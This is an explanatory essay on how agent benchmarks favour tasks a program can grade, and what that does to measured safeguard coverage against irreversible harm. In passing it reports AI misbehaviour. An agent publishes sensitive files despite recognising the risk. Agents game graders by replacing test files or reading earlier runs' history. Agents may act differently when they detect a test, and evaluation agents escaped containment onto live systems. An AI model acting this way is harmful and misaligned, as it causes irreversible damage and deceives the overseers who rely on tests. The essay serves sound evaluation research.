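# Gradeability Bias in Agent Test Suites: Which Tasks Get Tested and What That Does to Measured Safety

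## What makes an agent task gradeable, and what is safeguard coverage?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Developers measure agents with test suites, which are fixed sets of tasks with environments to act in and rules for scoring. A published test suite is called a benchmark. A programmer can write a short script that checks whether an agent fixed a bug, and can run it a thousand times overnight. It is much harder to write a script that checks whether an agent handled a complaint wisely. Gradeability bias is the distortion in test results that occurs when designers are more likely to include tasks that a program can score.

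The bias matters for safety because agents can do kinds of damage that chatbots cannot. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a chatbot's failure as informational, because the user notices the wrong answer and discards it. An agent's failure is operational, and its effects persist after the conversation ends. Developers use test suites to measure how well their safeguards prevent such failures, so a suite that omits the tasks where safeguards fail will make the safeguards look better than they are.

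### How a test of an agent works

A test starts with an environment, such as a folder of code, a copy of a database or a mock website. The agent receives an instruction and a set of tools, and it acts until it finishes or gives up. Graders can then score the record of what the agent did and the final state of the environment, which can differ. In an example from Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent tells a customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

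Designers score runs in four main ways:

- A state check is a program that inspects what the agent left behind, such as files or database rows.
- A unit test is a program that runs code the agent wrote and compares the result with the correct one. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from Python projects, accepts a fix if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still do.
- A model judge is a language model that scores a run by reading its record, usually against a written rubric.
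- A human reviewer reads the record or the finished work and gives a verdict.

According to the Anthropic guide, grading programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid solution that their author did not foresee. Model judges handle open-ended work better, but they can give the same run different scores, and designers have to calibrate them against human experts. Human review is the slowest and most expensive method. Many tests combine methods. In the guide's example of a customer refund, a state check confirms that the refund went through, and a model judge decides whether the agent showed empathy.

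None of this is settled practice. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026 and wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026) excludes both safeguard testing and agent testing from its best-practice document on evaluations, though it notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

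### Four properties of a gradeable task

A gradeable task has a resettable environment, a checkable end state, an automatic score and fast feedback. Writing on AI training includes similar lists because training also needs many scored attempts. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), asks for an environment that is resettable, efficient (it allows many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five features of an easily verified task: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded scale of quality.

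A resettable environment is one that testers can return to the same starting state before every run. Without a reset, one run can affect the next. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier runs. Changes in the outside world can also break a test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, no longer worked because live websites had changed since the benchmark's release.

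A checkable end state is a condition of the environment that settles whether the agent succeeded, such as a booked seat. A conversation with a distressed customer may leave no such state, because success depends on how the agent spoke.

An automatic score comes from ordinary code, with no human reviewer or model judge. A task can have a checkable end state and still lack an automatic score, because people can often check what code cannot. Wei notes that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works properly. Writing a program that makes the same check takes considerable labour, and the program may never judge some qualities, such as whether the page is pleasant to use, as well as a person can.

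Fast feedback means that the score is available soon after the run. Wei's standard is a few seconds. His counterexample is a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to verify across a population. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites the harmful drug thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

A task can have some of these properties without the others. When an agent trades shares in a live market, a program can read the closing account balance immediately, but nobody can rerun the same day. The task of writing a strategy paper on an isolated machine is easy to reset but hard to score. If an agent designs a diet, a program could score the diet from clinical trial data, but only years later. Most real tasks are also partly gradeable. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats verifiability, the degree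 to which a machine can check that the output is correct, as a number between 0 and 1. It puts routine bug fixes near the top and standard reports, which a human must still review, near the bottom.

### Irreversible actions and the safeguards against them

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only at a cost comparable to the harm. The definition includes cost because money can repair a lot of damage, but a repair as expensive as the damage does little to reduce the loss. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for blocking risky agent actions, similarly defines an irreversible action as one that "cannot be undone or compensated after execution".

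*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a situation exactly: someone recorded the prior state in full, the person or agent responsible already has the authority to write that state back, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Any message to an outsider fails the last condition, even if there is a backup. For example, deleting a public post removes the text, but its readers still know what it said.

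Classifying actions this way also takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools that agents can call, and put 115 of them in the most severe of five classes. When one of them then reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might observe the action. The labels are a first attempt, and nobody has validated them independently.

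A safeguard is anything meant to stop a harmful action. It may be training that makes a model decline, a permission rule that blocks certain tools, a request for human confirmation, or a monitor that watches the run. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a working confirmation system. Its developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before any action labeled "always", such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with any labeled "never", such as scrolling a page. For actions labeled "maybe", such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether the user needs to approve.

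Safeguard coverage is the share of opportunities for irreversible harm in which the safeguard prevents the harm, with each opportunity weighted by its expected harm. An opportunity is a point in a task where the agent could take a harmful, irreversible action. Its expected harm is roughly how bad the result would be, multiplied by how likely it is if nothing intervenes.

The weighting matters because harms differ greatly in size. Suppose an agent has a hundred equally likely opportunities to cause harm, of which 99 would cost $100 each and one would cost $1 million. A safeguard that stops the 99 but misses the expensive one has a 99% success rate by count, but its coverage weighted by harm is just under 1%.

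Usage data suggest that irreversible actions are a small part of what agents do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, or individual agent actions, made through Anthropic's public API and classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The figure is approximate because Claude classified the calls, often without information about the wider system around them. Anthropic adds that a single error among the rare high-risk actions can still have significant consequences. A suite that mirrored this traffic would contain about eight irreversible actions per thousand calls, which would barely affect an unweighted score. The study also found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, but this does not measure safeguard coverage, because a safeguard can be present and still fail.

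### A database and a supplier

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete every customer record older than seven years from a test copy of its database. A program can check nearly everything that matters: the old rows are gone, the newer rows remain, and the other tables are unchanged. The last check is easy to forget. Zhu and colleagues advise designers to inspect what should stay the same in the environment as well as what should change, since otherwise an agent can do damage outside its task and still pass. Reloading a snapshot resets the test, and scoring takes seconds. Human judgment is needed mainly to write the rule, for instance to decide whether records involved in a legal dispute are exempt.

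If the agent made the same deletion on the live database and removed too much, staff would probably notice when they next looked for a missing customer, and they could restore a backup if they had one. But the repair can also go wrong. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with a small database, undoing an agent's change also erased a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a state check that compared only the beginning and the end would have passed it.

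Now suppose the company receives fewer parts than it ordered, the supplier insists that it shipped them all, and an agent has to settle the dispute by email. A program can confirm that the agent wrote to the right address, attached the delivery note and kept any payment under its limit, and that someone marked the dispute as closed. The important questions are whether the agent's emails conceded that the company had miscounted, whether they revealed that the company has no other source for the part, and whether the settlement was fair, given how much the company needs this supplier next year. Answering them takes someone who knows the trade, and two such people might disagree.

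The harm would also appear late. An unwise admission might surface months later in a legal claim. A resentful supplier might raise its prices at the next renewal, and nobody may ever trace that loss to the email. *Metis AI* (2026) describes such consequences as legal, financial or reputational effects that "propagate through human systems and cannot be undone". Designers can test the task by having a second language model play the supplier, and this test can be reset. However, the simulation does not include the supplier's lawyers or later contract renewals, so it may end before any harm occurs.

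The safeguards also face different problems. A permission rule can forbid the agent to delete more than a thousand rows, but a rule that caps payments at $5,000 doesn't stop the agent from sending an email with a sentence that concedes liability for $50,000. A confirmation request shows the email to a person, who has to notice that sentence in a courteous and otherwise sensible message.

Gradeable tasks are not always safe. *Metis AI* gives the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. The action is irreversible, but a program could score it immediately. Some tasks are hard to grade but mostly harmless, such as choosing the style of an internal memo. Whether tasks that risk irreversible harm also tend to be harder to grade depends on how real tasks are distributed.

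### Selection bias and grading error

A test suite can mislead through selection bias, where it contains the wrong mix of tasks, or through grading error, where a task in the suite receives the wrong score. Gradeability bias is a kind of selection bias, so better graders on the existing tasks do not remove it.

Much of the published criticism of agent benchmarks concerns grading errors and other faults in the tasks they include. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, were impossible by design, such as requests to change a ticket that allows no changes. The test counted an unchanged database as success, so an agent that did nothing passed every one. Grading errors can also lower scores. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader expected 96.124991 and marked 96.12 as wrong.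 The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed the faults and the model ran with less restrictive tools and instructions.

*Research Update*, a small study by the research organisation METR, shows both grading error and a selection effect. METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use as it stood. If the tests are supposed to measure finished work, those four passes were grading errors. METR also notes that it chose only tasks for which the original programmers had written tests, and that such tasks may be more clearly scoped than most. Grading the submissions more carefully would not correct this selection effect,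 because it would give no information about the tasks METR left out.

Leaving tasks out does not by itself make a measurement wrong. A suite made up entirely of database tasks would give the right figure for safeguard coverage if safeguards worked equally well on supplier disputes. The case that gradeability bias seriously inflates measured coverage therefore rests on three claims:

1. Test designers leave out hard-to-grade tasks, or include fewer of them than real use contains.
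2. Irreversible harm concentrates in those tasks.
3. Safeguards prevent a smaller share of the harm in those tasks than in the ones that suites include.

Each claim could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence. Counting the tasks in existing suites and comparing them with real work can help show what designers leave out. Incident records can help show where the harm falls, although slow harms that nobody traces to an agent will be missing from the records too. The claim about safeguards is the hardest to test because someone must judge whether a safeguard worked on the tasks where success is difficult to judge.

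## Why do test designers prefer tasks that a program can grade?

Test designers have good reasons to prefer tasks that a program can grade, and most of them are about money and statistics. Another reason applies to tests of irreversible harm, where a designer cannot let an agent do permanent damage to find out whether it would.

### Cheap runs and narrower error bars

An agent may behave differently each time it attempts the same task, so testers want many runs. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 212 tasks that each contain a safety risk, and on a harmless version of each task. It covered 51 combinations of a model and a harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. Each combination ran both versions of each task four times, for a total of 51 × 2 × 4 × 212 = 86,496 runs. The median run took 185 seconds, and a program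 graded the result. At ten minutes per run, a person would have needed about 14,400 hours to do the grading, or seven years of full-time work.

More tasks also narrow the error bars. If an agent does harm on a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's harness Claude Code, did harm on 20.9% of the roughly 195 tasks whose harmless twins it could reliably complete, for a margin of about 6 percentage points. With 20 tasks the margin would be about 18 points, too wide to distinguish this agent from one that did harm half as often. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Repeating the same few tasks doesn't replace adding new ones, because repetition averages out the agent's randomness but adds no information about other tasks.

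METR has run into this limit in measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In a January 2026 note, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The original suite had only about 170 tasks. To measure horizons at 99% reliability, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. Rare, severe harms call for at least that much reliability, so the tests that matter most for irreversible actions need the most tasks.

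Automatic grading also makes comparisons cleaner. Feng and colleagues start every run in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, and apply the same checks to every agent. They found that the model GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of eligible tasks in a simple harness called Mini-SWE-agent and on 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. If a different panel of people had graded the runs in each harness, differences between the panels could have caused part of that gap.

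### The cost of human baselines

METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks so it can measure how long they take. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, told Filan that these baselines had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars for the main set of tasks, and possibly a few hundred thousand. Long tasks are more expensive to baseline because they require rarer expertise and people fail them more often. Creating the tasks costs even more than the baselines.

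A program that grades the agent can also grade a human expert's attempt at the same task, so the designer pays the expert only to do the work. Without such a program, the designer must pay a second expert to grade the first one's attempt, and must also pay for grading every run by every model.

METR's tasks come mostly from software, partly because programs can grade them. Rein told Filan that measurement is much easier where a program can verify the output, and gave creative fiction as a case where it is hard. But METR also worries most about AI systems that speed up AI research, and software skills are directly relevant to that danger. AI developers concentrate on software too. Counting the tasks in a suite therefore cannot by itself show how much of the imbalance comes from grading.

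### Test tasks double as training tasks

Gradeable tasks are also useful to the companies that train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the high-scoring attempts. Developers can run enormous numbers of attempts because no person has to judge them. A task with a resettable environment and an automatic score can serve as a test or a training environment with little change.

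METR points out that anything a program can grade can become a training environment, and that developers already train models extensively this way. To keep gradeable tasks from overestimating real-world performance, test designers therefore have to build environments more realistic than the developers' own, which METR considers hard.

METR's argument is about capability. It would apply to safety if developers also trained agents to avoid harm on program-scored tasks, because the agents would then get more practice at the kind of caution that test suites can measure than at any other kind. That is plausible, but it needs separate evidence.

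### Nobody can test the real thing twice

A test has to be repeatable and harmless, so it can't include irreversible actions in the real world. Suppose a tester wants to measure how often an agent would publish a company's confidential files. If the agent published real files on the first run, it would harm the company, and a second run would be pointless because the files would no longer be confidential. The tester therefore uses invented files and a publishing service that no outsider can see.

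An action that a reset can easily undo is reversible by definition, so a resettable test can only simulate irreversible actions.

In one V3AST-Bench run, a user asked the model Kimi-K3, running in Codex, to make a company's internal support files downloadable without a login and to publish the release. In its reasoning, the model recognised that this would expose sensitive customer data and considered pausing, but it then cited its instructions to work autonomously and went ahead. Feng and colleagues note that this action "cannot be undone", but they could discard the container that stood in for the real system and run the task again. The run is evidence that the agent would take such an action, but it doesn't show who would have downloaded the files or how much harm the leak would have done.

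A stand-in works only if the agent treats it like the real thing. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may infer that it is in a test. It may then become overly cautious if it expects a safety test, or put the task ahead of safety if it expects a performance test.

Even a simulated test can do real harm if its containment fails. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their isolated environment and ran unauthorised code on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incidents like this give designers a strong reason to keep dangerous tests small and sealed off.

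### How V3AST-Bench admits a task

V3AST-Bench, published in October 2026, has unusually explicit rules for admitting tasks. Its designers began with user complaints about Codex and Claude Code, and with Claude Code's policy on what the agent may do without asking. Before writing any tasks, they sorted the hazards into nine types, such as destructive operations, data leaks and deceptive output. They sorted them by the prohibited action or effect "that a task can verify", so verifiability shaped the list of risks from the start.

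The next step was to write a blueprint for each task, describing the engineering job, the trap, the cue that should warn a careful agent, a harmful path, a safe path, and the evidence needed to distinguish the two paths. A language model proposed ten blueprints per round, and a second model scored each one from 1 to 5 on realism, access to a safe path, a single safety decision, unavoidable exposure to the risk, verifiable outcomes, and novelty. Blueprints with at least 24 of 30 points passed, those with 18 to 23 went to human reviewers, and the rest were rejected. Reviewers could overrule any of these decisions.

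A blueprint could in principle pass with the lowest mark for verifiability, since a 1 there and 5s on the other five criteria add up to 26. It would then fail at the building stage, where a coding agent has to write a working detector for the harm. Before using a task, the designers run it along each intended path and check that the detector distinguishes the outcomes.

The main filters each remove something different:

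- **Verifiable outcomes.** This filter removes harms that no program can recognise, such as an unwise concession in an email. It also narrows some of the harms that remain. One task on deception asks for a report with three figures when the data for the third are missing. The detector fails a report that invents the third figure and passes one that marks it as missing. It would not catch a report with correct figures and a misleading emphasis.
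- **A single safety decision.** Designers split any scenario that combines separate threats, so that a failure points to one cause. The pieces survive, but the combination does not. The suite therefore has little room for harm that builds up through several individually defensible choices, as in a long negotiation.
- **A safe path that takes no more effort.** This rule stops a designer from mistaking a hard task for an unsafe agent. It also removes cases in which the safe choice is slower, such as waiting a day for a colleague's approval.
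- **Harmless simulation.** Fake credentials, disposable files and local servers replace the real ones. The filter removes real outsiders, along with anything they might do after the run ends.

Automation also affects which safeguards the suite can test. Feng and colleagues wanted agents to make the tested decision without frequent approval requests, so they ran Claude Code with its permission checks off and Codex without its approvals or built-in sandbox. They caution that the results do not describe agents under strong safeguards. Testing confirmation requests properly would require a person, or a realistic simulation of one, to answer them in thousands of runs.

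Task selection can make an agent look better in some respects and worse in others. One selection step raises the measured harm. The designers tried each pair of tasks on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and aimed for pairs in which it caused harm on the risky task and completed the harmless twin. They needed a documented reason to keep any other pair. This favours tasks on which at least one weak agent misbehaves, so the 20.9% figure for Claude Opus 4.8 does not estimate how often the agent does harm in ordinary use.

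### The case for a narrow but reliable test

Designers can argue that a reliable score on a narrow task is more useful than an unreliable score on a realistic one. Suppose an agent does harm in 5% of runs, and a new safeguard halves the rate to 2.5%. With a perfect grader, a tester needs about 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose instead that the tasks are more realistic, but the grader misclassifies 10% of harmful runs and 10% of harmless runs. The expected measured rates become 14% and 12%, and the tester needs about 4,400 runs of each version. Without the safeguard, about two thirds of the runs that the grader marks as harmful would actually be harmless.

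Faulty tasks and labels distort results more when the harm being measured is rarer. METR notes that measuring 99% reliability requires a test in which far fewer than 1% of the tasks or labels are faulty. If such faults capped every score at 98%, the estimated 99% time horizon, meaning the length of task a model can complete 99% of the time, would be zero for every model.

A program can also detect harm that a reader would miss. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that installs a malicious software package, which sends passwords to an outside server during installation. The record of the run may show only an ordinary command and a success message, but the server's log shows that the passwords arrived. For this kind of harm, a state check is cheaper than having a person read the record, and it provides better evidence.

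The argument is strongest when a test finds a fault. An agent that leaks a fake password has shown a real weakness, however narrow the task. A good score supports a weaker conclusion, because each detector can flag only the harm its designer specified.

SWE-bench Verified shows how much work designers will do to get a trustworthy score. Some tests in the original SWE-bench did not reliably detect whether a fix was correct, so people vetted the tests by hand for the Verified version, which OpenAI released in 2024. Such filtering makes the remaining scores more credible, but it favours bug reports that are clear and easy to test. Despite the vetting, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

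### Automatic graders can also be wrong

The case for narrow tests assumes that the program grades correctly. Zhu and colleagues examined that assumption in ten popular benchmarks using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers how a benchmark sets up its tasks, scores them and reports the results. In seven, a passing score did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven had faults in the tasks, such as shortcuts or impossible requests, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting.

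Some of the errors were large enough to change a ranking. The do-nothing agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. On SWE-bench Verified, hand-vetted tests still accepted wrong fixes, and 24% of the top 50 positions on its leaderboard were incorrect. Zhu and colleagues also report these faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on measured success |
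|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | An agent can replace the test files with a test that always passes | A score of 100% without solving any task |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looks for a delay command in the database log, even if the database never executed it | 32.5% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | 31 percentage points too high |
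| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and a model judge accepts some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Live websites changed, so the grader looks for page elements that no longer exist | 28 percentage points too low for one agent |

A faulty grading program makes the same mistake on every run, so more runs only narrow the error bars around a wrong score. Human graders make mistakes too, but averaging the scores of several graders reduces the error if their mistakes are independent. Designers who compare a noisy human score with a precise automatic one may therefore overrate the automatic one.

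Still, a fault in a program is easier to find and fix than a fault in someone's judgment. Anyone with the code can rerun the test. The checklist helped CVE-Bench's designers remove an overestimate of 33 percentage points. During construction, Feng and colleagues compare their detectors' verdicts with the run records and investigate any disagreement. The checklist's findings weaken the claim that automatic scores are reliable by default, but they do not show that human scores would be better.

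### The same problem in schools

Educational testers faced a similar choice decades earlier. When teachers marked copies of the same geometry paper in 1913, the 116 marks ranged from 28 to 92 percent. Multiple-choice questions removed disagreement between markers and were cheap to score.

Frederiksen (1981), in *The Real Test Bias*, a report for the American testing organisation ETS, argued that multiple-choice tests, because they were economical, had "virtually driven out" tests in which students construct their own answers. He was concerned that schools under pressure to raise their scores teach what the tests measure, so a narrow test discourages teaching everything else. Frederiksen published an article of the same name in *American Psychologist* in 1984. Reinforcement learning on gradeable tasks gives AI developers a similar incentive, except that developers can also train a model on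 the test tasks themselves.

In the studies Frederiksen reviewed, test format made little difference for basic skills but mattered for complex problem-solving. If the same is true of agents, a gradeable suite could be a fair guide to routine work but a poor guide to work that needs judgment. Frederiksen also suggested that schools could justify less efficient tests by using them in teaching, to give students practice and feedback.

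Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) provides terms for two flaws in how a test measures its construct, the quality it is supposed to measure, such as mathematical knowledge. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something else affects the score. This can make a test too hard, as when a mathematics test demands so much reading that poor readers fail it, or too easy, as when the wording of a question gives away the answer.

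In Messick's terms, gradeability bias is a form of construct underrepresentation, because the tests miss part of what they are meant to measure, which here is safeguard coverage. Most of the faults that Zhu and colleagues found are construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that something other than the construct affected the scores. The do-nothing agent passed without any skill, and changes to websites made OSWorld harder whichever agent was tested. Messick held that both problems occur in every assessment, including realistic simulations. A designer who replaces narrow tasks with lifelike ones may cover more of the construct but also let in more irrelevant influences.

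Messick also insisted that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A low harm rate on V3AST-Bench can be good evidence that a coding agent avoids the specified harms in short tasks inside a container. A developer who wants to apply that result to all of the agent's work needs further evidence that the untested tasks would give a similar result.

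## How much open-ended work is missing from agent benchmarks?

Nobody has directly measured how much open-ended work agent benchmarks leave out. The best evidence comes from two comparisons. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared the subject matter of 43 benchmarks with the jobs Americans do, and METR compared its own software tasks with real software work. Both comparisons found large gaps, but neither isolates gradeability as the cause.

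### Matching benchmark tasks to occupations

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They included a benchmark if its agents act in an interactive environment and at least some of its tasks correspond to real work. The collection covers programming, web navigation, office software, scientific research, social interaction and a little physical work.

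They matched the tasks to O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in 1,016 occupations. They classified the work by domain, using O\*NET's 23 job families, and by skill, using 41 types of activity such as getting information or working with computers. GPT-5 read each task's instructions and listed every domain and skill the task involved.

Many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, so Wang and colleagues sampled each benchmark in small batches until new batches added few new categories. This left 10,288 tasks. They used only 300 of WorkArena's 16,833 tasks, for example. The results therefore reflect the variety of published benchmarks more than their size.

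GPT-5 assigned a domain to 91.2% of the tasks and a skill to 95.5%. The paper gives two different accounts of how people checked these mappings. According to the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. According to the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. On either account, roughly one mapping in ten is doubtful. Vague instructions caused most of the disagreements reported in the appendix. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could count as media work or as computing.

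### Management and law barely appear

The tasks fall overwhelmingly in the computer and mathematical job family, which employs 7.6% of US workers. *AI Agents for Human Work*, the project's website, emphasises that the other 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the other work is physical and a software agent could not do it. It is fairer to look at other jobs that people do mostly on computers. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label the tasks in each occupation as digital or physical, and then calculated the digital share of each job family:

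| Job family | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column gives shares of 19,179 examples, so there are about 270 examples of management and 60 of legal work. The total exceeds the number of sampled tasks, presumably because a task that spans several domains counts once in each. The mapping's error rate makes the legal figure very uncertain, since 60 misplaced examples could double it or reduce it to zero. Law is also a small profession, so even a representative collection would contain few legal tasks. Management is a stronger case of missing work because it accounts for a large part of US wages.

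Benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment when each occupation is weighted by how important the skill is to it. They include very little interaction with other people, which most jobs require and which an agent would need in order to settle a dispute with a supplier by email.

Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain classification (56.5%) and 85.4% of the skills. But a single task is enough for a category to count as covered, so these percentages are a poor measure of how thoroughly the benchmarks test each category. Tasks in the neglected fields also tend to be simple. Wang and colleagues had a language model divide agents' runs into steps and measured complexity by the number of steps. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps.

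Occupation is only a rough proxy for gradeability. In legal work, a program can check whether a contract contains a required clause, but in software work it can't easily judge whether a team chose a sensible design. The occupational data show that benchmarks neglect management, but not what share of the missing management tasks would be hard to grade or how many open-ended programming tasks are also missing.

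Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to "methodological convenience", meaning that designers favour fields where it is easy to write instructions and verify success. The data fit that explanation, but the researchers did not measure how verifiable each field is or test it against other explanations.

### How METR's tasks differ from real software work

Gaps within a single field are more informative, because differences between occupations cannot explain them. METR described such gaps in the paper that introduced the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They list five systematic differences between these tasks and real work:

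- Code in the test environment scores every task. Solutions therefore have to fit a set format, which tends to make the tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgments.
- No task involves cooperating or competing with other autonomous agents.
- Few tasks require the agent to make efficient use of a limited resource.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

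Agents may also do better on tasks that can be scored automatically. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which analyses METR's results, notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks.

The shortage of punishing tasks matters most for irreversible harm. Agents can often repair their mistakes in these tests, so the results are little evidence of whether an agent takes care before a step it can't undo. Kwa and colleagues say they avoided punishing tasks partly to reduce the cost of human baselines. If one slip ruins an expert's attempt after seven hours, METR has paid for the attempt but still doesn't know how long the task takes. A better grading program would not remove this reason for leaving such tasks out.

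METR's tasks also require less background knowledge than a typical task in the middle of a larger project. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that all of them are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. It also acknowledges that the distribution METR draws its tasks from is not well defined. This makes the gap hard to quantify, because the share of work that a suite omits depends on what work it is supposed to represent.

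### Sixteen signs of messy work

To study these differences, METR devised 16 "messiness" factors. Two contractors and one researcher rated the tasks, leaving out those that take a person less than a minute. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has, from 0 to 16. Three factors are especially relevant to gradeability and irreversible harm:

- "Not easily resettable" means that the agent would have difficulty returning the relevant parts of the environment to their starting state. Raters assume that the agent has not done anything obviously foolish, such as deleting the whole environment.
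- "Irreversible mistake availability" means that a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the task that permanently lowers the best achievable score. The imagined professional is at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field and does not know the specific task.
- "Not purely automatic scoring" means that a program does not do all of the scoring. A task can also qualify if its instructions include a rule that the program does not check, such as a ban on reverse-engineering a component.

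METR's idea of a reset differs from the tester's reset described earlier. A tester can restore a snapshot after any run, but the agent may be unable to undo a mistake during the run. If a task allows only five guesses, the agent cannot get a wasted guess back, even though the next run starts with five again. Such a task can test caution without doing real damage, but the penalty is a lower score, so the factor does not measure how much harm a similar mistake would cause outside the test.

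The other 13 factors cover a wide range of difficulties:

| Factor | A task has it if... |
|---|---|
| Real life source | it comes from a real problem or represents a complete piece of real work, without deliberate simplification |
| Resource limited | success depends on careful use of something the agent cannot replenish |
| Dynamic environment | the environment changes in important ways even if the agent does nothing |
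| Difficult counterfactuals | the agent cannot easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect |
| Implicit generalizability required | the result must serve its implied purpose as well as meet the stated conditions, and graders check this |
| Non explicit scoring description | missing information about the scoring leaves the agent unsure how to proceed |
| Suboptimal behavior exploited | an opponent takes advantage of the agent's weaknesses |
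| No provided verification mechanisms | the agent has no ready way to check its answer during the run |
| Real-time coordination | the agent must coordinate with others or manage several processes at once |
| Self modification required | the agent must change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| Self improvement required | the agent must permanently improve its own performance on a wide range of tasks |
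| Information seeking required | the agent must gather information that it could not have known in advance |
| Novel situation | an unusual property of the task causes much of the difficulty |

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8, so the suite contains no very messy tasks by METR's measure. The score counts every factor equally, so it does not show how many tasks allow irreversible mistakes, and a task could score 4 without allowing any.

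### Agents do worse on messier tasks

After accounting for task length, Kwa and colleagues found that agents' success rates fell by about 8 percentage points for each additional point of messiness. If an agent completes 60% of tasks of a certain length that score 3, this estimate implies that it would complete about 20% of equally long tasks that score 8. Extending the same straight line to a score of 12 would give a success rate of −12%, so the relationship must change somewhere beyond the range METR tested, and we can't learn how from its suite.

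When METR divided the tasks into a messier and a less messy half, success rates were lower on the messier half but rose at a similar pace on both. The older models davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 completed none of the messier tasks, but later models improved steadily, with no sign of a plateau. The results run only to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to METR's emphasis on the full suite. No model in the study completed more than 30% of the messier half, and he argues that this should have been the main result because those tasks are more realistic. He has a good case for giving the figure more prominence. But messier tasks also tend to take longer, and agents do worse on long tasks whether or not they are messy, so the low success rate reflects both messiness and length.

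The 8-point estimate may exaggerate the effect of messiness. METR acknowledges that it chose factors it expected to make tasks harder and to affect the performance of the models it was studying. This choice also makes the estimate less reliable for models released much earlier or later.

The correction for length is another weak point. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Because messier tasks tend to be longer, an error in the length correction could make the effect of messiness look larger or smaller than it is.

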